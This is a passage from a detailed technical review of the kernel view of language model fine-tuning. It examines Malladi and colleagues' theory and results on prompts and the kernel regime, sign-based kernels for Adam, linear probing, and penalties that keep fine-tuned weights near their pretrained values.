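The first two terms add up to −χ times the kernel, with each layer's share of the kernel weighted by its learning rate. The third term is proportional to χ². During pretraining χ does not shrink with width, so all three terms have similar sizes and the network learns features. When the model is fine-tuned on a natural task, χ shrinks as width grows, and the third term becomes negligible compared with the other two.

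The general proof starts with a network of many layers trained by SGD. The assumption is that χ_max, the largest output derivative on the training set before fine-tuning, shrinks like 1/n^d for some positive d.

The first step is to show that the output derivatives χ stay small. Each update changes the output by an amount proportional to the current χ. The second derivative of the loss has an upper bound, so a small change in the output causes only a small change in χ. By induction, χ remains of order χ_max after any fixed number of steps.

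The second step replaces the small output derivative with a small learning rate. An SGD update contains the product of the learning rate η and the output derivative χ, so a derivative of order 1/n^d has the same effect as one of ordinary size with a learning rate n^d times smaller.

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu computed a single exponent r from how a network's initial weights and learning rates scale with its width n. They showed that stable, non-trivial networks learn features when r = 0 and follow a fixed kernel when r > 0. Dividing the learning rate by n^d raises r by d. A network that learned features throughout pretraining therefore enters the kernel regime when fine-tuning starts.

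The remaining step is to show that Yang and Hu's kernel regime implies linearization and fixed features, and the printed proof of this step has a gap. A layer's gradient is the product of the activations that enter the layer and the derivative of the output with respect to the values that leave it. For features to be fixed, the relative change in both factors must vanish as the width grows, but the proof shows only that the change in the second factor stays bounded. The gap looks repairable. One exponent in the proof uses the pretraining learning rate where the smaller fine-tuning rate seems to belong, and with the smaller rate the change vanishes.

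Malladi and colleagues extend the argument to other architectures by tracking the sizes of quantities step by step through the network's computation, and to a sign-based approximation of Adam. Because the sign of a gradient doesn't depend on its size, a small χ no longer makes the steps small, so they have to assume that the fine-tuning learning rate shrinks in proportion to χ_max.

### How much the theorem assumes

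The theoretical result depends mostly on the natural-task condition. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a model that learned features in pretraining would not show kernel behavior in fine-tuning. In the theory, prompt-based fine-tuning is just more pretraining, except that the model is assumed to know the answers already. The proof isn't circular, because it has to show that the nonlinear part of the change disappears faster than the linear part. But for someone who doubts that real tasks are close to natural, the theorem adds no reason to expect kernel behavior.

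The bound on the error is relative to χ_max, the largest output derivative at the start of fine-tuning. As χ goes to zero, the change in output at each step and its first-order prediction both go to zero, so they would agree trivially in absolute terms. Malladi and colleagues therefore divide both by χ_max in their formal definition, which requires the error to be small compared with χ_max. For squared loss, the output derivative is the distance to the target, so the error is small compared with the largest correction that fine-tuning has to make on the training set. The guarantee is less informative for inputs whose outputs need to move much less than that.

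The proof has a further limitation for cross-entropy loss, because it covers only a fixed number of steps as the width grows, too few to reduce the loss much. Suppose a two-class model gives the right answer a probability of 99%, so that χ has size 0.01, and that the learning rate times the kernel value is 1. Each step then raises the score by at most 0.01, but halving χ requires raising it by about 0.7, which takes about 100 steps. At 99.99%, it takes about 10,000. As the model improves with width, a fixed number of steps reduces the loss by a smaller and smaller fraction. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the usual kind of training, which runs until the loss has fallen substantially.

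Real models are also far from the limit. Malladi and colleagues proposed a test that takes little compute: check whether the output derivative falls when the same architecture gets wider. They describe this decrease as necessary but not sufficient for a task to be natural. They compared RoBERTa-base (width 768) with RoBERTa-large (width 1,024), which is also deeper because it is hard to find public models that differ only in width. The table gives the average output derivative on nine tasks and whether each was among the eight, of fourteen tested, that showed kernel behavior.

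| Task | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | Kernel behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | yes |
| MR | 0.32 | 0.25 | yes |
| CR | 0.26 | 0.25 | yes |
| MPQA | 0.38 | 0.40 | no |
| Subj | 0.43 | 0.46 | yes |
| QNLI | 0.48 | 0.48 | no |
| RTE | 0.48 | 0.47 | yes, but weak linearization |
| MRPC | 0.56 | 0.52 | yes |
| QQP | 0.49 | 0.52 | yes |

The derivative falls on four tasks, rises on three and stays the same on two. Its average over all nine falls from 0.413 to 0.408. This gives the condition very little support, but the test is weak in either direction because it compares only two models, and they differ in depth.

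The sizes of the derivatives are a bigger problem for the proposed mechanism. If these are averages of absolute values, a two-class model that always answered 50% would average 0.5, and RoBERTa-base averages about 0.5 or more on four of the nine tasks. MPQA starts with a smaller derivative than Subj, RTE, MRPC and QQP, yet it is the only one of the five without kernel behavior. So the average starting derivative doesn't sort the tasks as the theory suggests, though it does distinguish the three review tasks where the kernel view works best.

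### Results with and without a prompt

The comparison between prompts and new output layers supports the theory better. Malladi and colleagues repeated their experiments with a new output layer in place of the prompt. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy of SGD fine-tuning, followed by that of kernel regression.

| Task | Prompt, 16 per class | New layer, 16 per class | Prompt, 512 per class | New layer, 512 per class |
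|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.0 / 88.3 | 79.7 / 62.3 | 92.0 / 91.0 | 91.4 / 85.9 |
| CR | 93.3 / 93.2 | 86.6 / 67.5 | 94.3 / 94.4 | 95.4 / 92.2 |
| RTE | 60.0 / 60.0 | 50.2 / 48.7 | 76.3 / 74.2 | 70.9 / 55.7 |
| MNLI | 59.2 / 53.0 | 35.2 / 34.9 | 78.4 / 67.4 | 77.8 / 57.6 |
| TREC | 80.3 / 56.0 | 62.7 / 58.7 | 97.2 / 88.2 | 97.2 / 93.3 |
| AG News | 84.2 / 82.1 | 82.3 / 81.3 | 89.9 / 88.4 | 90.1 / 89.1 |

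On SST-2 with 16 reviews per class, removing the prompt lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points for fine-tuning and 26 for kernel regression. Fine-tuning with a new layer instead of the prompt reaches 79.7%, barely above the 79.0% that the prompted model achieves without fine-tuning.

With 512 examples per class, fine-tuning with a new layer comes within a point of fine-tuning with a prompt on both SST-2 and MNLI. The kernel without a prompt stays about 5 points behind the prompted kernel on SST-2 and about 10 points behind on MNLI. Given enough data, fine-tuning can make up for the missing prompt but the kernel can't, which suggests that fine-tuning without a prompt improves on the features it starts with.

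Kernels with a prompt beat those without one on the six tasks that Malladi and colleagues plotted (SST-2, MR, CR, QNLI, QQP and RTE), but their conclusion that this happens consistently does not hold across all 14 tasks. On TREC, the kernel does better without the prompt at every dataset size. On AG News, the kernel stays within about a point of fine-tuning even with no prompt and a new layer. The 16-point gap that the paper highlights for the unprompted setting comes from QQP with 64 examples per class, where the kernel's score had a standard deviation of 19 points across draws. The gaps on SST-2 and CR in the table are equally large and much less noisy.

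The prompt also affects how closely kernel regression matches fine-tuning. With a "null prompt", the input is only the review followed by a blank, which the model still fills with "great" or "terrible". On SST-2 with 16 reviews per class, switching from the hand-written prompt to the null prompt lowers accuracy from 89.0% to 88.1% for fine-tuning, but from 88.3% to 78.3% for kernel regression. The gap between the two methods with the null prompt is smaller on MR (82.8% for fine-tuning against 78.7% for the kernel) and smaller still on CR (93.4% against 91.7%).

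With prompts from an automatic search, unlike with null prompts, the kernel stayed within two points of fine-tuning on SST-2, MR and CR, much as it did with hand-written prompts. Malladi and colleagues suggest that null prompts fail because the task is no longer natural. This is plausible, since a bare review gives no cue that an adjective should come next, but it remains a hypothesis because a match in accuracy doesn't show how the output derivative depends on the prompt.

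### Why some tasks fail

Malladi and colleagues explain the failures on TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA by looking at the prompts.

For TREC, the prompt is a blank and a colon in front of the question. The model has to fill the blank with one of six words, such as "Human", "Location" or "Number". "A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" argues that a colon is too weak a signal that the missing word should describe the type of question.

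For MNLI and SNLI, the prompt joins the two sentences with a question mark, a blank and a comma, and the model fills in "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". "A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" describes the sentences with "Maybe" as ungrammatical. QNLI uses the same template with only "Yes" and "No", but its first text is often a question that can't be answered yes or no, such as where something happened. MPQA uses the film-review prompt "It was ___.", which is meant to follow a whole sentence, but many MPQA inputs are only one or two words long.

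TREC best supports this account, because the kernel improves there when the prompt is removed. The other explanations are guesses made after seeing the results, and they don't fit some similar tasks well. RTE uses the same template and label words as QNLI. QQP asks whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, so it also puts "Yes" or "No" after questions that often have no such answer. Yet both RTE and QQP are among the eight tasks with kernel behavior.

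The entailment tasks, in which the model judges whether one text follows from another, fit the mechanism even worse. Under this mechanism, fine-tuning should stay closest to linear when the pretrained model does well from the start. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-base does much better than guessing on MNLI and SNLI, yet the kernel falls far short of fine-tuning on both. On QNLI and RTE, the pretrained model is barely better than guessing, yet the kernel comes much closer to fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues call this "a deeper mystery". A useful experiment would vary the prompt on one entailment task and record the starting output derivative and the quality of the linearization for each version.

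### Two parts of the kernel

A new output layer affects more than the starting errors, because its weights also enter the kernel. Write the model as f(x) = V·h(x) + b, where h(x) is the last hidden representation, V the matrix of output weights and b a constant for each class. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, split the eNTK into two parts:

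k(x, x′) = (⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩ + 1)·I + V J(x) J(x′)ᵀ Vᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, with one row per class, and J(x) is the derivative of h(x) with respect to all the weights before the output layer.

The first part comes from training the output layer and compares inputs only by their hidden representations. It is the kernel for linear probing, which trains only that layer. The second part comes from training everything else and depends on V. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) calls these parts the representation and gradient components and uses the same split to study reinforcement learning.

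V appears twice in the gradient part, so making V ten times larger multiplies that part by 100 and leaves the representation part unchanged. In the kernel regime, the change in h(x) from one step contains V only once, so it is ten times larger. A network with the larger V therefore needs only a tenth as much change in its hidden representations to produce the same change in output through the earlier layers.

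This is a second way to keep feature changes small, besides a small output derivative. The sizes of the output weights and the starting errors both depend on how one prepares the output layer.

### Training the new layer first

The usual preparation, proposed by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues in 2022, is linear probing followed by fine-tuning the whole network. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) summarizes their argument that fine-tuning with a random output layer can distort good pretrained features and make the model generalize worse.

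Tomihari and Sato derive a central step of that argument from the kernel view. In a model with two linear layers, fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged for any input orthogonal to all the training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but not those of other inputs, which is harmful if the pretrained features were good and the training set is small.

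Ren and colleagues analyze the same effect using the distance between the correct label and the predicted probabilities, which they call energy. This distance is the size of the output derivative. They show that the average change in the hidden representation is at most a constant times the average energy at the start of fine-tuning. They describe this bound as loose, but it expresses the mechanism that Malladi and colleagues propose for prompts, applied to hidden representations instead of tangent features. Training the output layer alone for longer before fine-tuning leaves less energy to change the layers below it.

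However, less change is not always better. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, which used images and graphs instead of text, accuracy was usually highest when they stopped probing (training the output layer separately) before the output layer had converged. For a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and then fine-tuned to recognize flowers, test accuracy was 77.0% with no probing, 84.9% after 200 epochs of probing and 86.8% at the best stopping point. For a network pretrained on CIFAR-10, a small dataset of everyday objects and animals, the corresponding scores on the same flowers were 60.7%, 44.0% and 63.7%. The CIFAR-10 features suited flowers badly, and after probing, the output layer classified only 7% of the training images correctly. That left plenty of energy, so a shortage of energy can't explain why the long probing lowered accuracy.

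Tomihari and Sato measured how probing affects the kernel of RoBERTa-base. On CB, a three-class entailment dataset, probing increased the norm of the output weights from 0.95 to 24.8, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.96. Training with cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the weights as long as the layer can't classify every example perfectly.

| Measurement on CB | Random new layer | After linear probing |
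|---|---|---|
| Norm of the output weights | 0.95 | 24.8 |
| Size of the representation part | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Size of the gradient part | 13.9 | 7,250 |
| Gradient part's effect relative to the whole kernel's | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Test accuracy of regression with the full kernel | 79.8% | 86.3% |

The gradient part grew about 520-fold. The norm of the output weights grew about 26-fold, and the square of that is about 680, so the growth in the norm accounts for the order of magnitude. After probing, nearly all of the first change in output comes through the earlier layers, although their features have to move less to produce it. To test the role of the norm, Tomihari and Sato rescaled the output weights before fine-tuning and measured how far the features moved on SST-5, their out-of-distribution data. Larger weights led to smaller feature changes in almost every case. Their formulas assume a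 single epoch of training in the kernel regime, but this experiment doesn't depend on that assumption.

These results make the scores that Malladi and colleagues got without prompts harder to explain. They also started fine-tuning from a probed output layer, so the errors on the training examples should have been small, but the kernel still did far worse than fine-tuning. Unless their probes fitted the training data poorly, small initial training errors are not enough to make the kernel match fine-tuning.

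A possible reason is the starting value of V, which kernel regression keeps fixed in the gradient part. With a prompt, V contains the pretrained weights for words such as "great" and "terrible", which were learned from an enormous amount of text. With a new layer, V is learned from only a few dozen labelled reviews. If that V points in a poor direction, the gradient part measures similarity badly. Fine-tuning can correct V during training, but kernel regression cannot.

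On SST-2, the unprompted kernel's accuracy rises from 62.3% with 16 reviews per class to 77.7% with 64 and 85.9% with 512, which fits this explanation. But kernel regression usually improves with more data anyway. One could separate the two effects by training the output layer on thousands of reviews, computing the kernel from that layer, and then fitting the kernel regression on only 32.

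## How Adam changes the kernel

The ordinary eNTK describes plain gradient steps, in which a weight with a gradient ten times larger moves ten times as far. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. So even if the network is linear in its weights, the ordinary kernel does not give the change in output under Adam.

### From Adam to sign steps

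For each weight, Adam keeps two moving averages, m of the recent gradients and v of their squares. The weight then changes by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. On the first step, this correction makes m equal to the gradient g and v equal to g², so the weight moves by η against the sign of its gradient, however large or small the gradient is.

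If η is small, the weights barely move over the next few steps, so the gradient on the full training set barely changes and m/√v stays close to the sign of g. *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Ma, Wu and E, 2020) describes stepping by the sign as the limit of Adam when the learning rate goes to zero and the averaging settings stay fixed. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) points out that switching off both averages gives exactly the same rule. Malladi and colleagues use this rule, called SignGD, to model early Adam training, and they report that it performs about as well as Adam in fine-tuning.

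The argument is weaker for small batches, because a weight's gradient varies from batch to batch even when the weights don't change. If the gradient alternates between 3 and −3, SignGD moves the weight back and forth by η, while Adam with the usual settings moves it by only about 5% of η, because the gradients nearly cancel out in its running average m.

### Two sign kernels

Suppose each step uses one training example xₜ. The gradient of the loss is the output derivative χₜ times the tangent features φ(xₜ), and the sign of a product is the product of the signs. SignGD therefore changes the weights by −η sign(χₜ) sign(φ(xₜ)). If linearization and fixed features hold, the output on another input x changes by

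−η sign(χₜ) ⟨φ(x), sign(φ(xₜ))⟩

The asymmetric sign kernel is the inner product of the test input's gradient with the signs of the training input's gradient. Only the signs of the training gradient appear because the optimizer discards its sizes. The test gradient is kept in full because it determines how the test output responds to a weight change. Standard methods for kernel regression need a symmetric kernel, so Malladi and colleagues also tried ⟨sign(φ(x)), sign(φ(x′))⟩, which is the number of weights on which the two gradients agree in sign minus the number on which they disagree. This symmetric version is convenient but does not follow from the derivation.

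Take a model with two weights and two inputs, x with gradient (3, 0.01) and x′ with gradient (0.01, 3).

| | Ordinary eNTK | Symmetric sign kernel | Asymmetric sign kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input with itself | 9.0001 | 2 | 3.01 |
| x with x′ | 0.06 | 2 | 3.01 |

Under the ordinary kernel, x and x′ are almost unrelated, so a plain gradient step that raises the output on x′ by 9 units raises the output on x by only 0.06. A sign step moves both weights by the same amount, even though the first weight hardly affects the output on x′. That weight strongly affects the output on x, so both outputs rise by 3.01η. Training on one example with sign steps can therefore change the output on inputs that are almost unrelated to it under the ordinary kernel.

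The effect can also depend on which input's output the step is meant to raise. If the gradient of x is (3, −0.01) instead, the ordinary kernel between x and x′ is exactly zero. A sign step that raises the output on x′ also raises the output on x by 2.99η, but a sign step that raises the output on x lowers the output on x′ by 2.99η. The symmetric sign kernel is also zero here, even though each step changes the output on the other input.

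In a large network many of these side effects should cancel. If the signs of an unrelated input's gradient are random relative to φ(x), the asymmetric kernel between that input and x is typically about as large as the Euclidean length of φ(x). The kernel of x with itself is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of φ(x). When the gradient is spread evenly over 125 million weights, the kernel between the two inputs is about 11,000 times smaller than the kernel of x with itself. When a few weights dominate the gradient, as in the example, the two values are close and the spillover is large.

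*LESS* (2024) selects training data using a similar asymmetric comparison. It estimates which examples will help a model learn a target skill, replacing earlier formulas built for SGD with one that accounts for Adam. According to *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), LESS compares the plain gradient of a target example with the Adam update that a candidate training example would cause. It sums these comparisons over several checkpoints, so it doesn't need the features to stay fixed for the whole run.

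### Sign kernels on the fourteen tasks

When Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned with a prompt, SGD and Adam scored within 4 points of each other on all 14 tasks. The table gives scores at 64 examples per class (F1 for MRPC, accuracy for the rest).

| Task | Adam fine-tuning | Ordinary kernel | Symmetric sign kernel | Asymmetric sign kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
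| SST-5 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 49.1 | 43.6 |
| AG News | 86.8 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| MRPC | 80.9 | 79.2 | 77.4 | 77.3 |
| SNLI | 76.9 | 65.5 | 64.1 | 66.8 |
| TREC | 92.6 | 77.8 | 82.0 | 21.0 |

The symmetric sign kernel comes within 4 points of Adam on eight tasks and the asymmetric one on nine. But the ordinary kernel, which in theory is wrong for Adam, does at least as well. Leaving out TREC, its average distance from Adam's score is 3.1 points, against 3.8 for the symmetric sign kernel and 3.7 for the asymmetric one. These scores are therefore not evidence that the sign kernels describe Adam better. They mostly show that several kernels built from the pretrained gradients can solve the same easy tasks.

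TREC is the only task where the choice of kernel makes a very large difference. With 16 examples per class, Adam fine-tuning reaches 79.6% accuracy, the symmetric sign kernel 58.1% and the asymmetric one 22.7%. The asymmetric kernel has the better theoretical justification, but it does worse than the pretrained model without fine-tuning, which gets 27.4%.

Malladi and colleagues suspect the solver in cases where the asymmetric kernel trails the symmetric one. They borrowed a method that fits two sets of coefficients, α and β, by solving

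α/γ + Hβ = 1 and Hᵀα + β/γ = 1

where H is the kernel matrix with each entry multiplied by the labels of its two examples, and γ is a tuning parameter. Predictions then use β only. For every singular value σ of H, this system has the eigenvalues 1/γ + σ and 1/γ − σ, so the coefficients can blow up when γ is close to 1/σ. With a symmetric kernel α equals β, and only the harmless sum 1/γ + σ matters. This instability may be what went wrong on TREC, but the number of classes can't be the whole cause, because the same solver scored 64.6% on TREC without a prompt, slightly above the symmetric kernel's 63.5%.

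### The learning rate and AG News

Sign steps do not get smaller as the errors do, so the learning rate alone determines how far each step moves the weights. For RoBERTa-base, one sign step has a length of about 0.11 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and about 0.56 at 0.00005. This fivefold increase in the learning rate makes the linear part of the change in output five times larger and the leading error term of the linear approximation 25 times larger.

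AG News, the news-topic task, shows how this can take training out of kernel behavior even when a kernel can solve the task. Both sign kernels come within a point of Adam fine-tuning at 64 examples per class, so a linear solution of nearly the same quality exists. But with Adam, the Taylor expansion failed the linearization test in all five draws at both 16 and 64 examples per class. Malladi and colleagues suggest that their search settled on a larger learning rate than the task needed, which is plausible but untested. The search tried only 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005. Rerunning AG News at several smaller fixed rates would show whether the Taylor expansion passes the test without a loss of accuracy.

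There is also a theoretical reason to expect well-tuned Adam to leave the kernel regime more easily than SGD. In *Tensor Programs IVb*, Yang and Littwin (2023) show that when networks with the default random initialization are trained at the largest stable learning rate, SGD ends up in the kernel regime as width grows, while SignGD and Adam learn features. They suggest that this difference may contribute to Adam's success. Their result is for randomly initialized networks, so it is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights.

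### Why larger batches have no kernel

*Adaptive Optimization in the ∞-Width Limit* (Littwin and Yang, 2023) derives what replaces the neural tangent kernel when very wide, fully connected networks train with Adam-like optimizers. In the counterpart of the kernel limit for these optimizers, the features still stay fixed, but the change in output depends nonlinearly on the derivatives of the loss with respect to the output, so training is no longer gradient descent with a kernel. Yang and Littwin's longer paper extends this to other architectures and shows that SignGD (with ε set to zero) still has a true sign kernel when each batch holds a single example.

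The two inputs with gradients (3, 0.01) and (0.01, 3) show why. Suppose the output on x should rise, the output on x′ should fall, and both errors have size 1. A batch containing both inputs has the combined gradient (−2.99, 2.99), so the sign step changes the weights by η(1, −1). The output on x rises by 2.99η and the output on x′ falls by the same amount. If SignGD instead processes the inputs one at a time, the first step changes the weights by η(1, 1) and the second changes them by −η(1, 1), which returns them to their starting values.

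Kernel regression with either sign kernel also fails on this pair. All entries of the kernel matrix are equal, so no choice of coefficients can move the two outputs in different directions. With SGD, by contrast, two small steps, one on each example, have nearly the same effect as one step on both.

The update also changes abruptly with the size of the errors. If the error on x stays at 1 while the error on x′ grows from zero, the second weight keeps moving in the direction that reduces the error on x until the error on x′ passes 1/300, and then it reverses. No fixed kernel multiplied by the output derivatives can reproduce this jump.

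This example model is exactly linear in its weights and its features never change, so it meets both of Malladi and colleagues' conditions for kernel behavior. These conditions therefore do not guarantee that training with Adam behaves like kernel regression. Malladi and colleagues derive their kernel for batches of one example, but they fine-tuned with batches of two, four or eight.

Yang and Littwin replace the kernel with a nonlinear operator that takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on every example and returns the change in every output. For an optimizer with memory, such as Adam, the operator takes these derivatives from every training step so far. It still describes training with fixed features, but the formula with K⁻¹ and the analysis by eigenvalues no longer apply.

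*Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that the early progress of signed updates grows with the square root of the batch size, up to a saturation point, because a larger batch gives a more reliable sign. The early progress of SGD per step does not depend on batch size.

### Kernels with a frozen rescaling

Another way to get a kernel for Adam is to treat its rescaling as constant. Let M be the diagonal matrix with each weight's √v + ε on the diagonal. If M stays fixed and one ignores the averaging in m, each step is a gradient step with a different learning rate for each weight, and the kernel is

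k_M(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ φ(x′)

*Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) attributes this unified form to a survey by Kopaničáková and Riccietti. Setting M to the identity gives plain gradient descent. The kernel is symmetric and works with any batch size, but using it requires assuming that M changes slowly compared with the gradient steps. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) states the same condition for this approximation.

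For the two example inputs, this kernel differs greatly from the sign kernels. If training alternates between x and x′ with errors of equal size, √v settles near 2.12 for both weights. The kernel is then 4.24 for each input with itself and 0.03 between them, so almost no spillover remains. The sign kernel divides each example's gradient by its own size, whereas Adam divides it by an average over many batches. When gradients vary a lot between batches, the frozen version is probably closer to how Adam behaves, and Adam affects unrelated inputs less than the sign kernels suggest.

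Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, changes Adam to obtain a kernel. His variant averages v, Adam's running mean of squared gradients, over the width of a layer, so weights in the same layer share the same rescaling. The resulting predictor keeps the ordinary kernel, here for a layer with frozen input features. Adam's momentum and step sizes affect the predictor only through a coefficient for each training step. He tested this in a six-layer transformer trained on web text for 40,000 steps. Replacing the feedforward blocks with the new kernel gave a loss close to that of ordinary blocks with frozen features, while the standard kernel did worse. Sernau claims in the abstract that this erases the gap with finite models, but he leaves to future work whether it matches a network that learns features.

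None of these papers tests its kernel on fine-tuning a pretrained language model. AdamW, a widely used variant, adds another complication because it shrinks all weights slightly toward zero at every step. In the linearized model, this changes the output on x by an amount proportional to ⟨φ(x), θ⟩, which doesn't measure similarity to any training example. Malladi and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning without weight decay.

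### Runs of thousands of steps

Adam's usual settings average squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps, so in a long run v still reflects gradients from earlier in training. Suppose a weight's gradient suddenly falls from 1 to 0.1 and stays there. Adam's step immediately drops to about 0.1η, then recovers to 0.16η after 1,000 steps and 0.77η after 5,000. SignGD would keep taking steps of size η. In experiments with small transformers, *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (2024) also found that Adam's updates shrink earlier when the averaging window for v is longer, and that Adam's loss converges more slowly than SignGD's.

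Neither approximation is therefore reliable for a whole run of thousands of steps. Sign steps fit the start of training, and a frozen rescaling fits stretches in which gradient sizes are steady. Ma and colleagues observed oscillations, loss spikes or divergence late in training, depending on Adam's settings. The kernel can also change during training. *Coupling-Robust Accuracy in Multiphysics Physics Informed Neural Networks via Kronecker-Preconditioned Optimization* (2026) tracked an Adam-rescaled kernel in networks trained to solve physics equations and found that it grew on one strongly coupled problem. Those networks were not pretrained, so the size of the effect may differ in language models.

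A long run can stay close to linear even if no kernel describes it. The SST-2 runs in which the Taylor expansion recovered 93% of Adam's gain could last up to 4,096 steps. Malladi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 512 steps and kept the best one, so the weights they tested may come from much earlier in the run. Measuring the expansion at every checkpoint would show how long fine-tuning with Adam stays linear.

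## Forcing fine-tuning to stay linear, and what it costs

Practitioners can push fine-tuning toward linear behavior in two ways. They can add a penalty that holds the weights near their pretrained values, or they can train the network's linearized model instead. Both methods can lower accuracy, and the linearized model also needs more computation.

### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

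Rahimi Afzal and colleagues apply to language models the penalty that Hu, Li and Yu used against wrong labels. They minimize

‖f(X; θ) − Y‖² + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

where X stands for the training inputs, Y for their targets and ρ for the strength of the penalty. After each gradient step, the weights move back toward θ₀ by a fraction ηρ of their distance from it.

The experiments use a selective version of the penalty, which pulls the weights back toward θ₀ only when doing so would also lower the training loss. The penalty is therefore off while training makes steady progress away from θ₀. This keeps the training error from rising but makes the penalty weaker than the formula suggests.

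The theory consists mainly of two bounds. Let E be the size of the training error before fine-tuning, L a limit on how fast the outputs change as the weights move, and M a limit on how fast the gradients change. For a constant penalty, after training time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), the weights have moved at most

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE(1 − e^(−ρt))/ρ

Without a penalty, this limit is 2LEt and grows forever. With one, it levels off at 2LE/ρ.

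The other bound covers the gap between the network's outputs and those of a linearized model trained for the same time, with its own weights θ̄ₜ:

‖f(X; θₜ) − f_lin(X; θ̄ₜ)‖ ≤ 2L²E(4ME/ρ + 1)(t − (1 − e^(−ρt))/ρ)

The last factor approaches t − 1/ρ, so this bound keeps growing with training time even after the limit on weight movement has levelled off.

Part of the reason is that the proof applies the penalty only to the network. The linearized model trains without it and keeps fitting the data while the penalty restrains the network, which is where the "+ 1" in the formula comes from. As ρ goes to infinity, the network never leaves its starting point, and the bound tends to 2L²Et instead of zero. Comparing the network with a linearized model trained under the same penalty would test linearity more fairly, because the gap would be zero for any network that is exactly linear.

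With a strong penalty, the bound also becomes uninformative early in training. Neither model's training error ever exceeds E, so their outputs can't differ by more than 2E, but the simplified bound that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues give for strong penalties exceeds 2E by time 1/L². At that point the linearized model still has at least 13% of its starting error along the kernel direction it learns fastest, and more along the others.

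The two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x shows what the penalty does. Both weights start at 1, the target at x = 1 is 4, and the loss is half the squared error plus the penalty. Training then ends as follows:

| Penalty ρ | Network's output | Linearized model's output, same penalty | Share of the network's change that the Taylor expansion captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| 3 | 2.79 | 2.20 | 75% |
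| 30 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 95% |

The penalty makes the network more linear, but only by keeping its output close to the starting value of 1. A linearized model without a penalty would still reach 4, so the gap the theorem bounds grows from 0 to 1.21 and then 2.78.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to check whether the constants in the bounds are stable. They shifted the weights in random directions by up to 0.174 and found that the output's sensitivity to the input rose only from 0.0207 to 0.0211. But the bounds depend on its sensitivity to the weights instead. They also did not estimate M, which controls how quickly the network departs from linearity.

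### The sweep on RoBERTa-base

In the main experiment, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, using AdamW and a cross-entropy loss, although the theory assumes gradient descent on squared error. For each penalty, they measured accuracy, how far the weights had moved, and how far the outputs were from those of the linearized model, all at a single point in training.

| Penalty ρ | CoLA: weight movement | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: weight movement | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy |
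|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.67 | 2.519 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.28 | 80.15 | 1.589 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.695 | 1.32 | 80.15 | 0.700 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 1.25 | 79.38 | 0.424 | 2.96 | 92.4 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.57 | 0.336 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.59 | 0.292 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

The penalty clearly limits how far the weights move, but it has a much weaker effect on linearity. On CoLA, the strongest penalty cuts the movement by 71% but the gap by only 28%, and it lowers accuracy by 5 points. That loss is about half of what fine-tuning had gained over always answering "grammatical", which would score about 69%.

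On SST-2, a weak penalty (ρ = 0.1) makes the weights move 37% less but widens the gap by 22%. The gap falls below its unpenalized value only at ρ = 5, where it is 2.64. The bound allows this because one of its terms shrinks as the penalty grows while the other increases. Accuracy peaks at ρ = 0.5, where the gap is close to its largest, so the penalty probably helps there as ordinary regularization rather than by making training more linear.

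The method's most favorable result is at ρ = 10, where the gap falls by 24% on CoLA and 17% on SST-2 and accuracy drops by less than half a point on both. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conjecture that accuracy drops so little because equally good linear solutions exist near the pretrained weights. But on SST-2, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions is still 0.43 at ρ = 10, compared with 0.54 without a penalty, and it is 0.32 even at ρ = 50.

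These numbers don't support the title, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. An explanation of fine-tuning would have to cover the usual method, which doesn't include this penalty, but Rahimi Afzal and colleagues stress that their linearity analysis applies only to the penalized version. The three models they tested, RoBERTa-base, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, are also small by current standards, all about the same size. A more accurate claim would be that a penalty can make fine-tuning a small model somewhat more linear, often with little loss of accuracy.

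### Does the condition number predict performance?

If fine-tuning were kernel regression, one could judge a set-up from the kernel before training. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues propose doing this with the kernel matrix's condition number, (λ_max + σ)/(λ_min + σ), where λ_max and λ_min are the matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues and σ is a ridge term fixed at 0.0001. They computed it from only 32 training examples. On the Yelp review dataset this took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours, so the condition number would save a lot of time if it predicted results reliably.

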